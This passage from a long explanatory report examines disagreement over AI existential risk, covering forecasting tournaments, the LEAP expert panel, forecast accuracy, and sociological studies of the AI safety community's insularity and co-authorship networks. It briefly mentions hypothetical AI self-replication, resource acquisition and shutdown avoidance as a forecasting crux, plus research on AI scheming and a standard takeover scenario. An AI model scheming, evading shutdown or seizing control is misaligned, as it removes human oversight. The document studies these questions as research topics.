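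Membership of a community may help explain that difference. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and it pays a lot of attention to existential risk. A nuclear specialist might well have picked up an estimate of 2% from people worried about AI at a meetup, or might have gone because they already worried about human survival.

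Another commenter suspected that the experts who finished the tournament were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that humanity might go extinct. The commenter pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Spending months of spare time arguing about probabilities was normal for superforecasters but strange for most academics. The commenter suggested giving participants a personality test.

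The superforecasters don't represent all good forecasters either. A third reader named two forecasting groups with strong recent records, Samotsvety and Metaculus, whose estimates of AI risk were higher than the average superforecaster's. The reader admitted that these were only a few examples they had happened to notice.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how organisers ask for them. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the format would affect tournament participants less, because the experts had already formed views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a far smaller effect could substantially change the 0.38% estimate.

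### Months of argument

If the experts were worried because they knew more, they should have been able to pass on some of that knowledge, and they had four months and a financial reason to try. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when they will not soon be embarrassed by the results. Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition would predict similar behaviour.

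Participants offered more mundane explanations. One wrote that replies often took over a week, and by then it was hard to remember the reasoning behind the original forecast. The same person formed no connection with any of their dozen teammates, who were mostly anonymous. Another wanted live calls because they had never changed anyone's mind in a comment thread. One person, however, wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

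In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose the 22 participants for their opposing views, so these figures can't show how far specialists and superforecasters differ in general.

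The two groups looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points between them by only about one point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

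Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement, since each side could explain the other's arguments. They expected fairly similar things to happen before 2030, but disagreed about the decades after that and about how readily to believe that the world will change drastically. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. A good part of the dispute was therefore about when AI might do great harm and whether people would have time to respond.

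### A panel with four professions

The specialists in the tournament were mostly people who study disasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader group, usually known as LEAP. Its organisers invited people whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. In the first three monthly surveys, 339 experts gave a complete set of forecasts at least once.

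| Profession | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors; a median of 7,100 citations |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Staff of organisations such as RAND, Brookings, AI Now and the Future of Life Institute |

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. They typically spent 44 minutes on each early survey.

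Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on 68 forecasts of AI progress, including test scores, driverless taxis and the use of AI at work. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 20. The small excess is weak evidence that the professions differ, because many of the forecasts are versions of one question with different dates, so a fluke in one is likely to appear in others. Murphy and colleagues say the results cast doubt on the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress while company employees are optimistic.

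With so few people in each profession, the panel could have missed real differences. Murphy and colleagues measure the gap between two groups by pairing random members of each. The gap is the share of pairs in which the first person forecasts more progress, minus the share in which the second does. With 60 people in each profession, it must be at least about 0.2 to be statistically significant. The average gap between experts and the public was only 0.16, which was detectable because the public sample was large. But if the professions had also differed by 0.16, about a third of the 408 comparisons between them should have been significant. The typical gap between professions is therefore probably smaller than the gap between experts and the public.

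Members of the same profession disagreed considerably. On one question about mathematics, a quarter of all experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. Knowing that a panel member is an economist barely helps predict which quarter that person is in.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited to LEAP but 28% of respondents. The organisers defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk. When they gave such people less weight, the overall forecasts hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that their forecasts were similar to other people's. Even if they had expected progress half a standard deviation faster, halving their share would have lowered the average by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

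### Company staff and company leaders

The heads of AI companies expected much faster progress than the panel did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's second term, in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, suggesting five to ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, but its definition is demanding. AI must beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most panel members must agree that it has done so.

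Working for an AI company does not by itself explain this gap, because the panel's industry staff gave much the same forecasts as its economists. Company leaders may have other reasons to predict rapid progress, such as raising money. But the panel is a poor guide to opinion inside the leading companies, because employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited and only 8% of those who responded. The comparison is also between the panel's median and a few prominent individuals. The tenth of the panel who expect the fastest progress might agree with Altman, and the tenth of company heads who expect the slowest might agree with the panel's median.

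One of the numbers used to show the gap with company leaders was wrong, although the gap itself remains. The organisers first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. But they had asked what percentage of panel members would choose that scenario as the best description of 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that these questions have different answers. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 40% chance and think the panel will be nearly unanimous either way. On average, the forecaster would then expect about 40% of the panel to choose "rapid", but the most likely result would be close to 0%. The institute later corrected the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

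LEAP is also useful for testing claims about certainty, because members give a range as well as a best guess on many questions. For 2030 scores on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, the median lower and upper figures were 52% and 93% among experts, and 36% and 65% among the public. The public, who know less about AI, gave a narrower range, as Collins and Evans would expect of outsiders. MacKenzie's certainty trough puts the greatest certainty among a technology's promoters. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, fits it well, having put the probability that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". Hassabis's range of five to ten years fits it less well. A proper test would need ranges from many executives on the same questions the panel answered.

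### Forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP's first surveys were mainly about AI progress. In May and June 2026 the panel considered AI catastrophes, defined as events that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That threshold is far higher than the million deaths that could count as a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues, but far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

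| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary combines the experts into one group, so readers cannot tell from it whether economists and computer scientists agree about catastrophe as closely as they do about progress. But expectations about the speed of progress strongly affect forecasts of catastrophe. The typical expert thinks a catastrophe this century is five times as likely if progress is rapid.

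In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability for a catastrophe of the same size was 12%, with no assumption about the speed of AI progress. LEAP's wider group gave a lower probability even when assuming rapid progress. This fits the pattern of greater worry among risk specialists, though the two forecasts came from different people, four years apart.

Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Expecting such an event is compatible with the position of the superforecasters of 2022, who differed from specialists in doubting that AI would kill everyone.

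### Why profession matters less than specialising in risk

This may be partly because people choose a profession and a specialism for different reasons. Few people become economists because of their views on AI, so economists hold a wide range of views on it. The study of existential risk mostly attracts people who are already worried, so selection alone could produce a large gap between its specialists and everyone else.

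Forecasters of AI progress also share more evidence than forecasters of extinction. LEAP gives all its members the same background information, usually including the current value of what they are predicting. An economist and an engineer who both read that the best AI scored 19% on a test will start from 19%. Extinction has no current value, so each person has to choose a starting point. Superforecasters often start with how frequently similar events have happened, and since humans have never gone extinct, they start close to zero. A specialist may start with an argument about what a more intelligent system would do and reach a much higher estimate.

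Forecasts of AI progress can also be checked against results. In 2025 the superforecasters on LEAP expected AI to have less impact on society by 2040 than the experts did. By spring 2026 both groups had raised their expectations, and the superforecasters had moved about twice as far, closing roughly half of the gap. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. These forecasters can evidently change their minds about AI, including toward faster progress. The tournament's participants hardly changed their minds about extinction, but they had only one another's arguments to consider.

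People could agree completely about AI progress and still disagree about its danger. The institute found that the most and least worried participants in the tournament largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. They expected similar AI capabilities over the next few years but disagreed about whether people could control AI. Field's small survey showed a similar pattern.

The contrast between the two kinds of forecast may also be smaller than it looks. In the tournament, AI experts gave 3% and experts on other dangers gave 2%, so the field of expertise mattered little there too. The larger difference was between people who study threats to humanity and people who do not. No published result shows what LEAP's economists or company staff think about extinction.

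### Accuracy in the tournament

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
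| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. This suggests that the experts understood AI better, so an outsider might reasonably give more weight to their estimate of a 3% chance of extinction.

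The climate questions weaken this inference. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Specialists in both fields therefore expected more from new technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

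The institute also found that individuals' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. People who were good at predicting what other participants would say did give lower estimates, and the institute is examining whether this skill indicates good judgement about the distant future. But someone with a rare opinion may overestimate how many others share it, and so do badly on that measure even if the opinion is correct.

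### A Millennium Prize Problem, fourteen years early

In August and September 2025, LEAP's members estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040, 20% by 2030 and 10% by 2027.

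In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November, also with the help of AI. The panel had given only a 10% chance of success by the end of 2027, and the Navier–Stokes solution arrived more than a year before then. The panel seems to have done fairly well on its forecast for 2040, by which time it thought success more likely than not.

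The four professions' forecasts were wrong in similar ways. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), all categories of expert gave largely similar forecasts for each date, as did superforecasters and the public. Panel members who worked at AI companies were not clearly more accurate than economists.

Members' written reasons are more revealing about status and trust. Many who gave high probabilities cited Hassabis's January 2025 statement that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within about eighteen months. Members who gave low probabilities mostly ignored or dismissed it, and one referred to "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Another claimed expertise as a mathematician and argued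 that AI lacked the necessary creativity.

Hassabis had a stake in the matter, but this time he was closer to the truth than the two people with the best mathematical credentials. Members who believed him were also somewhat lucky, because a different company solved the problem, about twenty months after he spoke. Still, those who rejected the forecast because of who made it ignored useful information.

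The official scores may not match what happened. LEAP's question counts a solution only after a credible report from the Clay Institute, and a panel of five mathematicians must judge any claim that AI substantially assisted a human solver. Some members gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. These members were partly predicting the institute's procedures, so someone who expected AI to succeed in 2026 could sensibly have given a low probability.

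The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath also look too low. In mid-2025 the best model had solved 19% of the problems in the test's first three tiers. The median expert expected 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised fourth tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The panel's question excludes the fourth tier, but the problems in that tier are much harder, so a model that solves nearly all of them has very probably passed 75% on the first three. Experts did better than the public, who expected 50% by 2030. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between professions in the set of forecasts that includes this one.

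Company leaders who predicted rapid progress therefore have a better forecasting record on mathematics than the panel. Their record on employment is weaker so far. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), but most of the five-year period remains.

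These results cannot show which profession forecasts extinction risk best, because all four gave nearly the same forecasts about mathematics. The two questions are also closely related, and anyone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability would have got both wrong. A person who correctly predicted the Navier–Stokes solution may know a lot about training models to prove theorems but nothing about whether governments will react to a dangerous AI in time. The panel's members think rapid progress is more dangerous, so faster progress than expected is a reason for them to raise their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but this applies equally to all four professions.

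Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by then at 0.38% and the AI experts put it at 3%, which implies a 99.62% and a 97% chance of survival. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

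## Fieldwork, interviews and publication networks

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people who study threats to humanity made different forecasts from the superforecasters, whichever threat they specialised in. Surveys and panels record what such people believe, but reveal little about how they joined a community, whose approval they needed or whom they work with. Sociologists, interviewers and analysts of publication records have studied these questions in AI safety.

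### A community that grew up outside the universities

AI safety began at the edge of academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers say that his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to enter the field. Academics such as Bostrom and Stuart Russell later brought the subject to mainstream machine learning researchers, most of whom dismissed it until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion".

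Researchers whom universities would not reward had to earn their reputations elsewhere. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how they did this. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the four sites they analysed: web forums and career advice; AI forecasting; research papers; and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of good practice, describes their work as an ethnography based on observing such sites.

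Ahmed and her colleagues mainly argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models, while reading safety research on the same forums in the evenings. The community has now guided most of the student's big decisions, and it is also influencing companies, journalists and governments. This loop sustains itself because recruits write the research and forecasts that persuade more readers to join and more donors to give.

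Most disciplines have such a loop. Economists teach the students who become economists, and review one another's papers and grant applications. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in any depth, so their study can't show that the loop is tighter in AI safety than elsewhere. They do show that it survived the loss of a major funder. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the community through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when the FTX exchange went bankrupt.

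Members of the community said little in direct reply to the paper. When someone posted its opening on a forum that many of them use, one reader complained that they couldn't find the main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* is a more useful response. It accepts that AI safety relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a small group has great influence on policy, and it proposes rules, such as sharing research materials publicly, that would let outsiders check the group's claims. Critics have also taken up the original paper's description of the community. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, calls the community dynamic but insular.

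### Between universities, companies and non-profits

The sociologist Gil Eyal thinks Bourdieu's theory works better within fields than between them. He has since studied AI safety, which *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal, 2026) describes as a "space between fields", where universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments cooperate and exchange different kinds of capital. The paper draws on three studies, which examined technical safety experiments, who collaborates with whom on safety papers, and job advertisements.

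In the collaboration networks, they found that people with mixed credentials link the academic and commercial worlds. For example, someone with a doctorate, a few conference papers and two years at an AI company can write with both professors and engineers. In the advertisements, employers had to describe a job whose content nobody has settled. An earlier talk by Thieser and Eyal, announced in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), drew on 168 advertisements from the careers platform 80,000 Hours. Employers wanted candidates who combined academic rigour with commercial innovation, independent thought with teamwork, and technical skill with the ability to communicate well.

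The job advertisements are the weaker evidence. Employers in many industries ask for independent thinkers who work well in teams, so the study would need a comparison with advertisements for ordinary machine learning jobs. 80,000 Hours is also closely connected to effective altruism, and its listings show what one part of the community considers a safety job.

Thieser and colleagues argue that the field's contradictions are useful to it, rather than signs of immaturity or deception. One contradiction is that safety staff help to advance the technology whose risks they are trying to reduce. The meaning of "AI safety" is also unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and find that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field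 use the term. Under that definition, someone who removes racial bias from hiring software works in AI safety. A vague name lets a company, a charity and a government office all hire the same person for different reasons.

Ahmed's team describes a single community and Eyal's describes people moving between several worlds, but both can be right if the people who move mostly know one another. Transformer gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from 80,000 Hours and from two funders with ties to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

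### One career and four audiences

A researcher working between fields needs recognition from several audiences that value different things. Anna Lind, the hypothetical safety researcher whose 20% estimate could have come about in five different ways, might have reached her job as follows.

A student who writes good posts about alignment on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, may gain membership of the more selective Alignment Forum, which requires "significant trust" from existing members. Its moderators say that having a job in AI alignment is not enough. This recognition comes entirely from within the community, and it could harm her elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some ideas popular on LessWrong lead established academics to think its users are very confident and know very little.

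Next she wins a place on the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 the programme was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Employers can therefore see that specialists picked her from a large crowd, and she has a mentor who can vouch for her, which matters in a field where people hire through acquaintances. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that choosing someone familiar is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger.

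She then publishes a paper at NeurIPS with her mentor. The reviewers are machine learning researchers who may never have heard of MATS and may not care about extinction. Their approval helps her with universities, which give little credit for forum posts. It adds less to her reputation within AI safety, where most people who would care about the paper read it online months earlier.

Finally, an AI company hires her for its safety team. At OpenAI, the median technical salary is roughly five times the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science. Outsiders begin to assume she knows what is going on inside, although some company staff report having little more access to models than academics do. She may lose some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers, mostly for how they would look.

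Jacob Tsimerman skipped all four steps because a Fields Medal impresses every audience. On Lind's route, people who already worry about AI make the first two decisions about her. Someone who finds the danger absurd would probably not apply to MATS and would struggle to earn the trust of Alignment Forum users, so the route selects for people who take the danger seriously. Lind also spends months among her judges, hearing what they consider a normal estimate, so socialisation may also shape her views.

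MATS would be a good place to separate the effects of selection from those of the programme, because it rejects many applicants who are nearly as good as the ones it accepts. It could ask all applicants to estimate AI risk when they apply and again a year later. If the estimates of the narrowly accepted and the narrowly rejected diverged over that year, the difference would be an effect of the programme, whether through learning or socialisation.

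### Seventeen insiders on their own field

Gates mainly interviewed AI researchers outside the safety community. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people inside that community between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published. McLean looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds who were easy to reach. All 17 accepted to some degree that AI poses an existential risk. Nobody from MIRI was available, which was awkward because several respondents criticised it.

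McLean asked people to give their own view of the world without deferring to others, and found more disagreement than expected. Seven people accepted to some extent the standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Their answers about the movement's mistakes also varied widely.

| Criticism of AI safety | Respondents who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
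| Relies too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Communicates badly with the wider world | 6 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which safety concerns helped to create, are probably bad for the world | 5 |
| People do not think enough for themselves | 4 |
| Too close to the leading companies | 3 |

These figures are minimums, because McLean did not ask everyone about each criticism. The nine who did not mention insularity may have agreed with the eight who did. The eight also meant different things by insularity. Two complained of hostility to AI ethics, two of too little contact with universities, two of ignorance of other disciplines, and two of off-putting jargon.

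Alex Turner objected to "hero worship" of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Daniel Filan thought newcomers were too eager to find the "community-approved way" of doing things. Holly Elmore suspected that people in AI safety had looked for technical solutions partly because they enjoy technical work. Elmore also thought the field's insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things as they did.

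Nearly all of this is testimony about other people. Ole Jorgensen guessed that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". If so, interviews cannot measure deference, because people who defer would sincerely report that they had reached their views independently.

The interviews are better evidence about how freely people can dissent. McLean's respondents criticised the field's founders by name, and many agreed to be named themselves. Some defended a past approach while abandoning it. Evan Hubinger, for example, thought MIRI's theoretical work had been reasonable when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he thought the best research was now all empirical. A closed sect would be unlikely to produce interviews like these. But the respondents were mostly senior, and a student hoping for a place at MATS might be more careful.

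### Off the record with company staff

The journalist Jasmine Sun has held hour-long, off-the-record interviews with researchers from the leading AI companies about their general views of AI. Some of the researchers were friends or acquaintances, and others were strangers. Sun described the results to the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026.

Sun asked people building AI what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost none of them knew what to say. Libertarians, left-wingers and people with no interest in politics agreed that many jobs would disappear within a few years and that the young would suffer most. Some kept building the technology because they were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, others because they thought someone would build it anyway or because they wanted to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" formed. A few influential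 people Sun met in AI circles were indifferent to whether humans stayed in charge. One worried that humans would, and asked, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Sun does not think this view is common inside the companies.

These conversations weaken the idea that company staff convince themselves their work is harmless. Kahan's theory predicts that people who build a technology will resist serious warnings about it, but the researchers Sun spoke to accepted one, at least about jobs, and found other ways to live with it. Someone who believes the technology is inevitable can admit that it is dangerous without feeling responsible for it.

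Sun also describes a ranking of attitudes in Silicon Valley, where "doomer" has become the lowest-status label. Doomers are seen as timid people who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution, while people who build something disruptive and boast about it are admired. Sun thinks this ranking steers impressionable young people away from careful work and towards capabilities research, although technical safety research suffers less because pioneers such as Hinton have warned about the dangers of AI.

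If Sun is right, status affects opinion in the industry indirectly, by influencing who takes which job. But Sun has given no figures for how many people feel this pressure or have changed their plans because of it. The twentyfold rise in applications to MATS shows that the label has not stopped young people from trying to enter AI safety, though more might have applied without it. Company staff may speak more frankly anonymously, but anonymity also prevents other researchers from checking who Sun's interviewees were or interviewing them again.

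### Insularity and the reasons for avoiding journals

The charge of insularity became more prominent in 2025 and 2026. Transformer, whose main funder is the large AI safety donor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a field concentrated in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or couples. It argues that groupthink can be mistaken for truth in such a setting, and that a few ideas can dominate research.

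One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how an AI model works in terms of its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Some language researchers also complain that the newcomers rediscover existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences.

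Grants alone can hardly explain the surge in attention to interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum analysis of the field's funding and publications, counted only about $1 million in interpretability grants and found that the topic received about 37 times the scientific attention that sum would predict. Grant records leave out what companies spend on their own staff, so Anthropic could still have made interpretability popular, through its research budget or simply because people admire its researchers.

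The second example concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers warned in 2025 that this work could repeat the errors of scientists who, some fifty years ago, thought they had taught apes language. Most of the papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI was near. People who expect to find scheming may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics wanted stricter research because they took the danger seriously.

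AI safety researchers have reasonable grounds for publishing outside journals. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, although Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety non-profit Apollo Research, contrasted this with three years in the rest of the world. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years will not want to spend much of that time writing and revising. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewing is unpaid and compulsory, and so many overworked reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, publicly condemned the practice. Forum posts are free to read and can attract detailed criticism within days. Another reason, according to McLean, is that MIRI and some others kept results secret because they feared helping companies build more powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the 17 respondents, thought such secrecy was usually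 a sign of weak results.

Speed is a good reason to publish online first, as nearly all machine learning researchers do, but not to skip submitting the work to a conference afterwards. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not submitting. They were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Researchers who give the first reason practically concede the charge of insularity. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends academic publishing because it takes people outside their own circle. Even a careless reviewer from outside may question an assumption that all of an author's friends share.

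Insularity also affects how much an outsider can learn from the community's estimates of AI risk. Averaging many estimates tends to cancel out individual errors, but not the errors that researchers share. If the errors of a hundred equally reliable researchers had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average estimate would be about as accurate as that of two independent researchers. McLean's respondents disagreed enough to show that they were not all repeating one source, but seventeen interviews aren't enough to measure how strongly their errors are correlated. The same calculation applies to machine learning professors who learned their scepticism from one another.

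The community may be opening up in some ways. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies began to fund safety research. A safety researcher can now make a career without the approval of a donor in Berkeley. But growth may also strengthen the habit of hiring acquaintances, because a friend's recommendation is more useful when there are many strangers to assess. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post on recruitment, pointed out that organisations must sort through a growing number of applications, some written with the help of AI.

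Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement has long excluded the public by design, keeping its discussions between researchers, executives and policymakers. Academic publishing would not address this complaint, because few members of the public read conference papers.

### Who writes papers with whom

Safety and ethics researchers attack one another in public, but those attacks don't show how rarely the two groups work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, nine covering machine learning or language processing in general and three specialising in ethics or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant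 papers, which left 6,442 by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant the paper had only safety keywords, 0 meant it had only ethics keywords, and anything in between meant it had both. Each author was scored the same way, based on all their papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
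| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors, a structure they call "deeply insular". But the table shows that half of the authors with more than one paper had used both vocabularies, which is hard to reconcile with such a divided network.

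The explanation seems to be that Roytburg and Miller's calculation had no separate category for mixed authors. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. If every collaboration was within safety, within ethics or between the two, then for every 100 between the two there were 277 within safety (100 × 0.735 / 0.265) and 214 within ethics (100 × 0.682 / 0.318). The share within a group is then (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100), or 83.1%, which matches the published figure.

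They can't simply have left out the mixed authors. Any joint paper by a safety author and an ethics author would have made at least one of them mixed, so leaving out mixed authors would have removed every collaboration between the two sides and the figure would have been 100%. They most likely put each mixed author on the side whose keywords that author used more.

The papers that connect two authors also help to determine their labels. An ethics researcher might write one paper containing three ethics keywords, then another with Lind containing five safety keywords and one ethics keyword. Five of her nine keywords would then be about safety, so she would count as a safety author. Her paper with Lind would count as a collaboration within safety, even though it is the sort of cooperation the study was looking for. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled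 the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the connection between papers and labels, so it can't correct for this problem. The true share of collaborations within each group is probably lower than 83.1%, by an unknown amount.

They also conclude that the two communities depend on a few go-betweens. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration is a general feature of this network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. The divide looks more modest on another measure, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs able to reach each other within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

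Specialists in any science mostly co-author papers with others in their own branch. To show that safety and ethics are unusually far apart, Roytburg and Miller would need to compare them with another pair of neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics. Their safety authors also differ somewhat from the community that Ahmed's team described. Conference proceedings leave out forum posts and papers that appeared only online, which include much of the work that critics consider most insular. The study's keywords also cover long-standing engineering problems, such as keeping a model accurate on unfamiliar data, that researchers can study without any interest in extinction.

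### One group by conference, the other by laboratory

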